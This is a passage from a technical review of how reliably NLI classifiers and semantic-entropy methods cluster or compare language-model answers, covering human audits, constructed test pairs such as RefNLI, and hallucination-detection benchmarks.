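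Errors are unlikely to be independent, because all nine comparisons involve the same first answer. If that answer has an odd wording or an extra detail, the classifier may reject several of the others for the same reason. At one extreme, all nine comparisons fail together on 5% of questions and succeed on the rest, so 95% of the clusterings are perfect. At the other extreme, no question has more than one error, and only 55% are perfect. An accuracy of 95% per pair is compatible with any share of perfect clusterings from 55% to 95%, so researchers who want to know how often clusterings are right have to check whole clusterings.

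A clustering with a mistake can still be useful. If one of ten equivalent answers is wrongly put in its own cluster, the entropy rises by only 0.33 nats, which may leave it below the threshold for a warning. The same mistake lowers pairwise agreement more than it lowers the accuracy of the comparisons. Eight of the nine comparisons are right (89%), but the misplaced answer is separated from all nine others, so only 36 of the 45 pairs (80%) agree with the person's sorting. This is one reason why the classifier's 0.85 on POTATO doesn't contradict the 92.7% on TriviaQA.

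### Why the figures are not comparable

| Audit | What people judged | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 300 cases per dataset | the researchers | 92.7% and 95.3% right |
| McCabe and colleagues | 100 answers to each of 131 questions | one annotator | 0.84–0.85 pairwise agreement for entailment methods |
| Lamb and colleagues | clusters for 100 questions | Claude 4.5, then the researchers | 94% right |
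| Chejarla | 200 merged pairs | one rater | 8% clearly wrong |

Chejarla's rater saw only pairs that the classifier had merged, so the audit couldn't find wrong splits, and its 8% error rate doesn't imply an accuracy of 92%. If 8% of all 9,812 merges are wrong, there are about 785 wrong merges, under 0.3% of the pairs compared. Nobody checked the other 287,651 pairs, which the classifier had kept separate. If just 1% of those were wrong splits, there would be nearly 2,900, more than three times the number of wrong merges.

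McCabe and colleagues separated the questions with a single meaning from the rest. The other audits don't report results this way, so easy questions raise their figures. When a model gives the same short answer ten times, almost any method clusters the answers correctly. If that happened on 40 of the 100 questions in the audit by Lamb and colleagues, the 94% would mean 54 right out of the remaining 60, or 90%, on the questions where the clustering makes a difference.

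All four audits used short answers to factual questions, so their figures don't apply to paragraphs. The audits also used classifiers of different sizes and answers from models that respond differently. A model trained for chat, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is more likely to produce a refusal in ten wordings than OPT, which only continues text. A fair ranking requires testing several judges on the same labelled pairs, as Farquhar and colleagues did in a comparison covered in a later section. Researchers can control how many pairs are equivalent by building them deliberately, as the next section describes.

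### Studies without an error rate

Some researchers inspected their clusters but did not count the errors. *Propaganda AI* (2025), which compares how different models answer contested questions, reports that a manual review found no systematic failures, such as contradictory answers in one cluster. The paper does not give the number of clusters reviewed, so the error rate could be 1% or 10%.

*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, leaves large-scale checking by experts to future work. It argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping of answers, not a uniquely correct one. That is fair where two groupings are equally defensible, but the choice still affects the score. The study's prompt told the model to group answers that recommend the same class of drug. Two different drugs from one class would count as agreement, even if only one suited the patient.

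*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) used human labels to choose an entailment classifier. Three people judged entailment between answers, and a majority vote settled each label. The researchers then picked the DeBERTa classifier that was most accurate on the creative problem-solving they wanted to study, instead of relying on accuracy on other tasks.

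### When people disagree

Each of these audits treats the human label as the truth, which is often doubtful for natural language inference. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five labellers had agreed.

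Carelessness explains little of the disagreement the researchers found. They required workers to pass a test of five easy pairs, mixed more easy pairs into the real work, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on those fell below 75%.

With 100 labels per pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". Three of the first five labellers mistakenly chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 chose neutral, since a person can wear headphones without listening to music. For another pair, the 100 labellers split evenly between entailment and neutral on whether a person "gliding with a huge parachute" is "falling to safety with the parachute".

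This limits the accuracy any program can reach. The changed MNLI labels make up 5.1% of the full development set of about 10,000 pairs, so a program that always predicted the majority of 100 people would score at most about 95% against the official labels. DeBERTa's 91.1% on MNLI is only about 4 points below that limit. If programs are instead tested on agreement with one randomly chosen person, none can expect to beat 50% on the parachute pair.

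The classifiers of 2020 were almost perfect on pairs with high human agreement and barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement. Newer models still have trouble with some of the clearer cases. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) tested 13 models on the MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI where at least 80% of people agreed. The best, Gemma-4-31B, matched the majority 94% of the time, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models scored 92% to 93%.

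People agree no more on contradiction than on the other labels in this dataset. Chan and colleagues found 275 MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI for which contradiction was the most common label. None was unanimous, and on average 62% of people chose contradiction. Gemma-4-31B labelled only 195 of the pairs as contradictions. One pair combines "The National Football League semifinals are set" with a statement that "they" could not disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy people labelled it a contradiction, but the organisers might have fixed the dates and promised not to announce them yet.

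Nie and colleagues picked contentious pairs for ChaosNLI, so people probably agree far more often about whether "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. But people still disagree somewhat on clearer pairs. In a pilot with 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original labellers had agreed, 50 new labels per pair had an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

Studies closer to clustering also found that the choice of labeller matters. *SECA* (2025) used a language model to check whether rephrased questions kept their meaning. The same model verdicts were 86.5% accurate against one annotator and 80.8% against another. The model accepted every rephrasing that either annotator accepted, but the annotators rejected 23% and 32% of those the model accepted. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators rated how coherent clusters of claims were on a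 scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings for 100 clusters had a correlation of only 0.44. They did better on a yes-or-no question, agreeing in 87% of 360 cases on whether a claim was missing from a cluster.

None of the four audits of clustered answers reports how often two people working independently would give the same label. The nine debatable merges in Chejarla's sample suggest that such disagreement isn't negligible, because counting them as errors raises the error rate from 8% to 12.5%. Much of the doubt probably concerns level of detail, as with "1998" and "1 October 1998". Without a measure of how often people agree on the same answers, it is unclear whether a classifier that scores 95% is making real mistakes in the other 5% or already agrees with the auditor as often as a second person would.

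## Constructed test pairs: false contradictions and wrongly separated answers

An audit covers the answers a model happened to produce, which may include few pairs that a classifier gets wrong. Researchers can instead build or select pairs that target a suspected weakness. These tests make a failure easy to see and explain, but the pairs are harder than average, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

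### Texts that describe different situations

One SNLI premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and its hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five labellers chose contradiction. The sentences conflict only if they describe the same road at the same time. Otherwise they are unrelated, and the right label is neutral.

Chen and colleagues call this assumption reference determinacy. SNLI and MNLI depend on it, because hardly any pair of everyday sentences would conflict without it. But training on such pairs gives a classifier little training in recognising that two texts are about different things. Chen and colleagues gave a RoBERTa classifier claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, paired with sentences from Wikipedia pages about something else. It predicted contradiction much more often than entailment, even for true claims.

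Assuming that texts describe the same situation does little harm when a detector compares ten short answers to one question, because the answers usually do. Two biographies of one person describe many events, so a sentence about a first marriage may seem to contradict one about a second. The risk of such false contradictions is greatest when the texts come from separate documents.

### The RefNLI benchmark

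Chen and colleagues built the RefNLI benchmark to measure the problem. They took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, another fact-checking dataset, and used a keyword search to retrieve ten Wikipedia passages per claim. The RoBERTa classifier then compared each claim with every sentence in its passages. They drew a random sample from the sentences that came from the wrong page but that RoBERTa had labelled as entailment or contradiction, and labelled 1,143 claim-sentence pairs by hand.

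They used four labels instead of three:

- **Neutral** (905 pairs): the sentence can't support or contradict the claim, whatever it refers to. One claim is about coal in Wales and the sentence is about deposits of rare-earth elements.
- **Ambiguous** (135 pairs): the answer depends on an unclear reference. The claim is that Sabbir Khan directed his first film in 2001, and the sentence reports that "he" did so in 2009.
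- **Contradiction** (66 pairs): both texts probably concern the same thing, and the claim is unlikely to be true given the sentence.
- **Entailment** (37 pairs): both texts probably concern the same thing, and the sentence fully supports the claim.

Three of the researchers independently labelled the pairs for a subset of 102 claims. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

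They then trained T5-large, a language model from 2019, on five NLI datasets separately and in various mixtures. One of the five, ANLI, contains hypotheses that people wrote specifically to fool strong classifiers. For comparison, they also prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model announced in 2023, with eight worked examples. The table covers contradictions only:

| Training data or model | Pairs marked contradictory | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall |
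|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 738 | 62 | 8.4% | 93.9% |
| MNLI | 568 | 62 | 10.9% | 93.9% |
| ANLI | 315 | 60 | 19.0% | 90.9% |
| VitaminC | 280 | 55 | 19.6% | 83.3% |
| FEVER | 143 | 9 | 6.3% | 13.6% |
| All five | 387 | 61 | 15.8% | 92.4% |
| All except MNLI | 269 | 60 | 22.3% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 106 | 39 | 36.8% | 59.1% |

The counts follow from the published percentages and add up to 1,008 pairs, so the scores leave out the 135 ambiguous pairs. Including them could only have lowered the precision, because none of them counts as a contradiction.

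The MNLI-trained model missed only four of the 66 contradictions, but it wrongly marked 506 other pairs as contradictory. Gemini missed 27 contradictions and wrongly marked only 67 pairs. Someone who plans to read every flagged pair might still prefer the MNLI-trained model, but a system that acts on the labels automatically would make fewer errors with Gemini.

These are not error rates for ordinary use, because RefNLI includes only pairs that RoBERTa labelled as entailment or contradiction. This excludes the irrelevant sentences that RoBERTa correctly called neutral, so the models probably flag a larger share of the non-contradictory pairs than they would among everything the search retrieved. It also excludes any contradictions that RoBERTa called neutral, so the measured recall may be too high. Both effects are probably stronger for the T5 models than for Gemini, because RoBERTa learned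 from much of the same data as they did and is likely to make similar mistakes. The gap between Gemini and the classifiers may therefore be smaller on pairs chosen another way.

Even so, the results are a reason not to take contradiction labels at face value. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) used an MNLI-trained classifier to compare 400 chatbot sentences with reference passages. The classifier labelled 131 (32.8%) as contradictions, which the study treats as direct evidence of factual divergence. But some of these sentences may be about something the passage doesn't discuss, so someone would have to read them to find the share of real conflicts.

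### Removing doubtful training pairs

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the false contradictions by filtering the training data. For each premise and hypothesis, they divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two. They discarded pairs labelled entailment or contradiction if this fraction was 0.15 or less, reasoning that the label probably depended on assuming a shared context. The filter would remove the race-car pair, which shares only the word "a" out of 17 distinct words, a fraction of 0.06.

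After this filtering, the model trained on all five datasets marked 276 pairs as contradictory instead of 387. Precision rose from 15.8% to 20.3% and recall fell from 92.4% to 84.9%. The AUROC for contradiction hardly changed (0.909 to 0.912), so the filter seems mainly to have made the model predict contradiction less often, and a stricter threshold might have had much the same effect. Leaving MNLI out of the mixture gave slightly higher precision with less loss of recall, although the differences are within the margins of error.

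There seem to be no published RefNLI results for models newer than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but a related experiment is somewhat encouraging. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced the premise in 279 pairs of mathematical statements with an unrelated theorem, "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four of the newer language models it tested correctly labelled essentially all of the resulting pairs neutral. However, a theorem from another topic is easier to recognise as irrelevant than RefNLI's sentences, which often share names and subject matter with the claims. A prompted judge that passes the theorem test could still fail on RefNLI.

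### Short and long versions of the same answer

False contradictions mostly affect scores such as SelfCheckGPT. Semantic entropy depends on whether the classifier finds entailment in both directions, so it can be wrong even if the classifier never predicts a contradiction. In September 2026, Hoche and colleagues published diagnostic pairs that test this two-way comparison.

They sampled answers to Natural Questions from Llama-3.1-8B and had a language model mark each answer correct or incorrect. For 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. For example, one answer to a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* is "Charles Darwin", while another adds that he published it in 1859. In another 1,000 pairs, they compared a correct full sentence with the dataset's reference answer, a bare name such as "Paris".

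They also built pairs that a detector should keep apart. In one set, a language model rewrote a correct sentence so that only the key fact changed, for example by replacing Darwin with Alfred Wallace. In the other, a correct and an incorrect sampled answer ended in the same four words:

| Pair | Correct verdict | Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | same | DeBERTa, entailment | 0.29 |
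| Full sentence and bare name | same | DeBERTa, entailment | 0.27 |
| Full sentence and bare name | same | sentence embeddings | 0.36 |
| Sentence and copy with a false key fact | different | sentence embeddings | 0.91 |
| Right and wrong answer with the same ending | different | hidden states | 0.87 |

The entailment score is the average probability of entailment in the two directions. The other scores are cosine similarities, which measure how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, up to a maximum of 1.

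### Is added detail a mistake?

The verdict "same" in the table's first row is debatable, because "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail that the book came out in 1859. Whether a detector should separate the two answers depends on whether the extra detail matters to the user, as with the year and the full date of the BSkyB launch.

Even so, added detail alone can't explain a score as low as 0.29, because the longer answer should still entail the shorter one. If the probability were near 1 in that direction and near 0 in the other, the average would be about 0.5. With an average of 0.29, the two probabilities add up to only 0.58, so the classifier must often have missed the entailment from the longer answer to the shorter one. A few pairs may not be equivalent, because some questions have several correct answers, but this is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

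The comparison of full sentences with bare names is a better test, because "The capital of France is Paris" adds nothing to "Paris" once the reader knows the question. The average here should be close to 1, but it is 0.27. Hoche and colleagues define their entailment comparison with the question attached to each answer, but they don't mention the question when describing the diagnostic pairs. If they compared the answers alone, the missing question would partly explain the low score.

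An average of 0.29 also doesn't mean that the classifier splits 71% of equivalent answers, because the pairs combine the extremes of 20 samples, and two typical answers differ less in length. Models also vary in how they phrase their answers. The hand checks that found accuracies above 92% for DeBERTa used short answers of similar form from an older model, whereas Hoche and colleagues put no limit on length. Wrong splits should therefore be more common with chatbots whose replies range from one word to a paragraph.

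### Contradictory sentences with similar wording

Embeddings fail in the opposite way. The two sentences about Darwin and Wallace have the same topic, structure and length, so their embeddings are nearly identical even though the sentences name different authors. Comparing only the last token's hidden states causes a similar problem, because those states mostly reflect how an answer ends. For example, "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" ends the same way when the name is changed to Jack Nicholson.

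A different threshold wouldn't solve this. The sentence encoder gave an average similarity score of 0.36 to equivalent answers that were worded differently and 0.91 to contradictory answers that were worded similarly. A threshold low enough to merge a typical equivalent pair would also merge nearly every contradictory pair. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained as a replacement reduces both problems, and a later section compares it with other judges.

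### Negation and word overlap

Classifiers also learned misleading shortcuts from the way people wrote the training pairs. A worker who has to write a definitely false caption can put "not" or "nobody" into a true one. Negation therefore appears in many hypotheses labelled contradiction, and a classifier can often predict the label without the premise. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) cites an early experiment in which a model that read only the hypotheses labelled 67% of SNLI correctly. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) cites a lower figure, 57.7%. Both are far above the third expected from random guessing.

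The shortcut gives the right answer for "A person is sleeping" and "Nobody is sleeping", but it fails when both texts are negative. In an example from Petrov's *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025), the premise is that a company "no longer manufactures" a smartphone, the hypothesis is that it "does not manufacture" it, and the classifier predicted contradiction. Such cases can't be rare, because about a quarter of English sentences contain negation, according to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025).

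Shared words cause the opposite error, because classifiers learn to associate them with entailment. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes a sentence in which a sales associate accuses a girl of stealing. An NLI classifier labelled the sentence as entailing "girl steals", although an accusation can be false. A detector that made this kind of mistake could group an answer that reports a rumour with one that states it as fact.

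Petrov measured how often small edits cause errors in ELECTRA-small, a classifier with only 14 million parameters. It got 89.8% of the SNLI test set right, but 74.9% of a set of automatically edited pairs whose correct label had changed. Among 20 errors he read, word overlap was the most common cause, followed by negation. However, a program produced the new labels, and some are doubtful. For example, the program labelled hiking on a "forest trail" a contradiction of hiking on a rocky mountain trail, although mountains can have forests. After training on some of the edited pairs, the classifier got 90.7% of the rest right, but part of that gain could come from learning patterns in the program's labels.

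### Do language models use the same shortcuts?

A prompted judge hasn't necessarily been trained to label NLI pairs, so it might avoid these shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* by deleting every noun from both texts. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to label, so a model that still labels the pairs well must be using the remaining words, such as "not", or have memorised them from its training data.

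The tests covered eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o, as well as classifiers trained for the task. The measure was how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept when words were removed. RoBERTa, for example, scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs, which is 54.5 points above chance. With the nouns removed, it kept 72% of that advantage and still labelled more than 72% of pairs correctly.

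All the models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which was designed to avoid such cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but this result comes from a single model run on only 400 pairs per dataset.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the difference. Two of the models have public training data, and pairs whose premises appeared there were no more robust than others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also created 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and kept only those on which human labellers agreed. Some pairs followed MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When they instead removed function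 words, which include "not" and "no", the models did worse on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others.

This is good evidence that language models can pick up the same cues as classifiers, but it doesn't show how often those cues lead to errors on complete sentences. A model may rely on "not" only when the more informative words have been removed, just as a person would guess from the words that remained.

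### Rewording one of the texts

Detectors compare answers that a model has phrased in different ways, so a useful classifier has to give the same label when only the wording changes. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six classifiers trained on MNLI. They took pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly and used a language model to write five rewordings of each hypothesis. They kept a rewording only if the same classifier predicted that it and the original entailed each other. In a sample of 100 rewordings, human annotators agreed that 99% were equivalent to the originals.

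For 12.9% of the MNLI pairs, at least one of the five rewordings changed the classifier's label. On SNLI and ANLI, which the classifiers hadn't trained on, the figure was 23.7%. The large DeBERTa model did slightly better than average on MNLI, at 11.5%. The share of all MNLI rewordings that changed the label could be anywhere from 2.6%, if only one did so for each affected pair, to 12.9%, if all five did.

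These changes also make the classifier's predictions logically inconsistent. It predicts that a premise entails a hypothesis and that the hypothesis is equivalent to its rewording, but also that the premise does not entail the rewording. Greedy clustering relies on these predictions being consistent whenever it compares a new answer with only one member of a cluster.

Prompted models aren't fully consistent either. When *Math Natural Language Inference* swapped the two statements in contradictory pairs, about a tenth of the models' verdicts changed, although contradiction holds in both directions by definition.

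Ordinary accuracy can hide this problem. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced a word that both sentences in a pair shared, such as "girl", with another that fitted both contexts, so the reasoning stayed the same. They made at least 20 variants of each pair. Classifiers and two language models from 2024 were about as accurate on individual variants as on the originals, but they scored considerably lower when a pair counted as correct only if they got most of its variants right. Replacing verbs caused the most difficulty.

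Two classifiers can have the same average accuracy but differ in how many pairs they get entirely right. Suppose each is right on about 90% of variants, with 20 variants per pair. One fails on every variant of a tenth of the pairs, so it is completely reliable on the other 90%. The other fails on two variants of every pair, so it is not completely reliable on any. A detector built on the second classifier would occasionally split answers wrongly on all sorts of questions, and no one could predict which.

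### Contradictions that an explanation removes

Some pairs look contradictory only because the texts leave something out. Chan and colleagues give the example of Cassie, who hates coffee and buys it every day. If her job includes buying coffee for her coworkers, both statements can be true.

They asked 13 language models to write explanations of this kind for 195 MNLI pairs that Gemma-4-31B had labelled as contradictions. An explanation succeeded if it didn't contradict the premise and Gemma judged that the premise and explanation together entailed the hypothesis. As a check, the researchers gave Gemma explanations that sounded relevant but explained nothing, and it rejected almost all of them.

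OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning switched on, did best, reconciling 122 of the 195 pairs (62.6%). The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, reconciled 16.4%. These pairs come from a dataset of sentences that people had found hard to label, so the success rate for clear contradictions is probably much lower.

A successful explanation proves that two texts can both be true in some situation. But in NLI, two texts also count as contradictory if they are very unlikely to both be true, and a writer can invent a far-fetched exception for almost any pair. A pair should therefore be judged by how ordinary the missing circumstance is. Plenty of people buy coffee for someone else, so the statements about Cassie are weak evidence of an error. Two different birthdays for the same person are much harder to explain.

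A detector could use this by asking a language model for the most plausible explanation and lowering the score when an ordinary one exists. But a fluent explanation could also lower the score for a real mistake, and the experiment didn't test whether reconciled pairs are less likely to contain errors.

### Why rare contradictions lead to low precision

RefNLI's low precision is due partly to the classifiers' mistakes, but also because contradictions were rare, making up only 66 of the 1,008 scored pairs. When contradictions are that rare, most of the pairs flagged by even a fairly accurate classifier are false alarms.

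Suppose a detector compares 1,000 pairs, of which 5% are real contradictions. It correctly flags 90% of the contradictions (45 of 50) and wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs (95 of 950), so its precision is 45/140, or about 32%. About two out of three flagged pairs are false alarms, even though the detector classifies 90% of each kind of pair correctly.

If *b* is the share of pairs that are real contradictions, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

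$$\text{precision}=\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}$$

The same detector gives very different results as *b* changes:

| Real contradictions | Correctly flagged, per 1,000 pairs | False alarms, per 1,000 pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If 5% of pairs are contradictions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% for precision to reach 90%. Raising recall to 100% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 10% would bring precision to only 34%.

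In RefNLI, Gemini wrongly flagged 67 of the 942 pairs that weren't contradictions, a false-alarm rate of 7%. By the formula, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 89% instead of 37% on a test set with equal numbers of contradictions and other pairs. A classifier's precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision on long documents, where most pairs of sentences are unrelated. In *CLASH* (2026), for example, two language models that searched whole policy documents had recall above 90% but precision below 14%.

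The share of real contradictions among repeated samples varies from one question to the next. When a model has learned the answer, nearly all its samples agree, so most of the contradictions a classifier reports are false, but many are real when the samples differ widely.

Combining many comparisons can reduce the number of false alarms. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with 20 samples, so a false-alarm rate of 10% produces two false contradictions per sentence on average, and one or two reports are weak evidence of a real contradiction. If the errors were independent, fewer than one sentence in 100,000 would receive ten or more false reports. But all 20 comparisons involve the same sentence, and if it contains a "not" that causes the classifier to make an error, the error can recur in most of them.

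## Benchmark experiments: finding wrong answers by disagreement

A detector can still be useful if its comparison step misjudges some pairs, because each score combines many comparisons. To test a whole detector, researchers label a model's answers as right or wrong and check whether the wrong ones get higher scores. The first experiments, from 2023 and 2024, gave encouraging results, but several benchmarks from 2026 gave much lower ones. Researchers have tested only some of the possible reasons for the difference.

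### SelfCheckGPT in 2023

Manakul and colleagues tested their method on passages by GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), which they describe as the best system available at the time. They drew 238 subjects at random from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each. Annotators then labelled all 1,908 sentences, marking 761 as major inaccuracies, meaning entirely made up, 631 as containing some false information and 516 as accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences and agreed fairly well on whether each was accurate, with a kappa of 0.75. When the two disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label.

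The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, for three tasks. The third, harder task is to find the entirely made-up sentences after removing 32 GPT-3 passages that were made up from start to finish. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages, also out of 100.

| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Accurate sentences | Made-up sentences, harder set | Correlation |
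|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.2 | 54.0 | 38.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 87.5 | 50.5 | 35.9 | 57.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
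| SelfCheckGPT, prompted ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 | 53.2 | 78.3 |

The NLI version's score of 92.5 looks nearly perfect partly because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. The score is 72% of the way from random to perfect ranking. For accurate sentences, the NLI version gets 54% of the way, and on the harder set only 22%, slightly less than BERTScore. Both the NLI and the prompted version still did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities in every column.

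A later experiment shows how misleading such a figure can be. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) applied the same methods to GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. GPT-4o got most of them wrong, so random ranking would score 86.3 for detecting inaccurate solutions and 13.7 for detecting accurate ones. The NLI version scored 87.6 and 17.5. The first score is only five points below its result on the biographies, but it is barely better than chance. Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the methods still detect wrong solutions well and only have trouble recognising correct ones. The NLI version's scores don't support this conclusion. The prompted version, with GPT-3.5 as judge, did clearly better than chance, scoring 95.7 and 57.0.

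### Semantic entropy in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of six models and five datasets. The models were Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They took 400 test questions each from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. The models had to answer in one brief sentence. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

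| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of wordings, without clustering | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

Some of these datasets come with a passage that contains the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them. This suited the method, because semantic entropy is meant to find errors that come from missing knowledge, and a model makes many of those when it has to rely on what it learned in training.

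Farquhar and colleagues call the result a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because some of the wrong answers were consistent errors, which it can't detect. But 0.790 is the relevant figure for a user who wants to know how well the method finds wrong answers of any kind.

### Three benchmarks from 2026

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers 17 datasets and HalluScan, by Cherif, covers three. Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, combined 31 measurements of a model's answers into one detector and also tested several of them alone. The table compares their results for semantic entropy on question answering with the 2024 result:

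| Study | Models | Questions | How answers were labelled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | six models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | five datasets | GPT-4 | 0.790 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and 14B | eight datasets, two of them multiple-choice | GPT-4o-mini | 0.587–0.660 |
| Bera and colleagues | Mistral 7B | seven datasets, one of them yes-or-no | similarity of embeddings | 0.595 |
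| Cherif | four models, 1.5 to 3 billion parameters | 150 questions from three datasets | automatic matching with reference answers | 0.527, after reversal |

The ranking of the methods also changed in OpenHalDet. On question answering, entropy without clustering did better than semantic entropy for all four models, by 3.6 to 5.7 points out of 100. Perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities of a single answer, did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.666 to 0.760. It also did better than the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, which scored 0.626 to 0.737. OpenHalDet tested all these methods on the same answers with the same labels, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of scores across studies. For these models, drawing and comparing five more answers worked less well than using the token probabilities of the first. Semantic entropy scored even lower on summaries, at 0.52 to 0.56.

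In HalluScan, semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the score, which raised the AUROC from 0.473 to 0.527. The suggested explanation is that small models repeat common misconceptions but phrase correct answers in varied ways. If so, the reversal should be clearest on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions, but entropy there tended to be higher for wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55 before reversal. The reversal was strongest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where it rests on only five wrong answers out of 200.

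Pooling the three datasets also distorts the result. The models got 93% of TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge, so about 87% of the pairs of a wrong and a right answer combine answers from different datasets. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly measures whether a detector gives higher scores to TruthfulQA than to ARC-Challenge, rather than whether it can tell right and wrong answers to similar questions apart.

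The same problem affects the main result of Bera and colleagues. Their combined detector reached 0.812 on all seven datasets together, but when they trained and tested it on each dataset separately, it averaged 0.634, ranging from 0.541 to 0.751. The drop may be due partly to smaller training sets and partly to the classifier learning which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. The paper also gives a total of 7,617 examples, although the datasets it lists add up to 6,017.

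Cluster entropy was the most informative measurement. Its AUROC was 0.28, which becomes 0.72 when the score is reversed, and a trained classifier can learn to make that reversal. The paper concludes that no single measurement is enough because all of them scored between 0.28 and 0.60, but this doesn't account for reversing the score.

### Why the later scores are often lower

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them can explain the gap. Experiments that changed one thing at a time are more useful. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) reported several in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. They drew 20 answers per question and computed seven disagreement scores from them.

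Detection scores clearly depend on the questions. With Llama 3.1 8B and the same sampling and scoring method, the counting version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.788 on HaluEval, 0.852 on CoQA and 0.920 on TriviaQA. The 2026 benchmarks include types of question that Farquhar and colleagues avoided, such as yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have only two meanings. Even the combined detector of Bera and colleagues scored only 0.541 on these. It scored 0.563 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage can't answer. Mistral 7B tended to make up answers to the unanswerable ones without any sign of uncertainty.

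**Stronger models** are a less convincing explanation. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli also tested Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, and got 0.783, 0.856 and 0.901, nearly the same as with Llama 3.1. Bera and colleagues got their low score with a Mistral model of the same size as the one in the 2024 experiment. Dong and colleagues measured 0.866 on TriviaQA for Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model. These benchmarks used fairly small open models, so they don't settle how well the method works on the strongest models of 2026.

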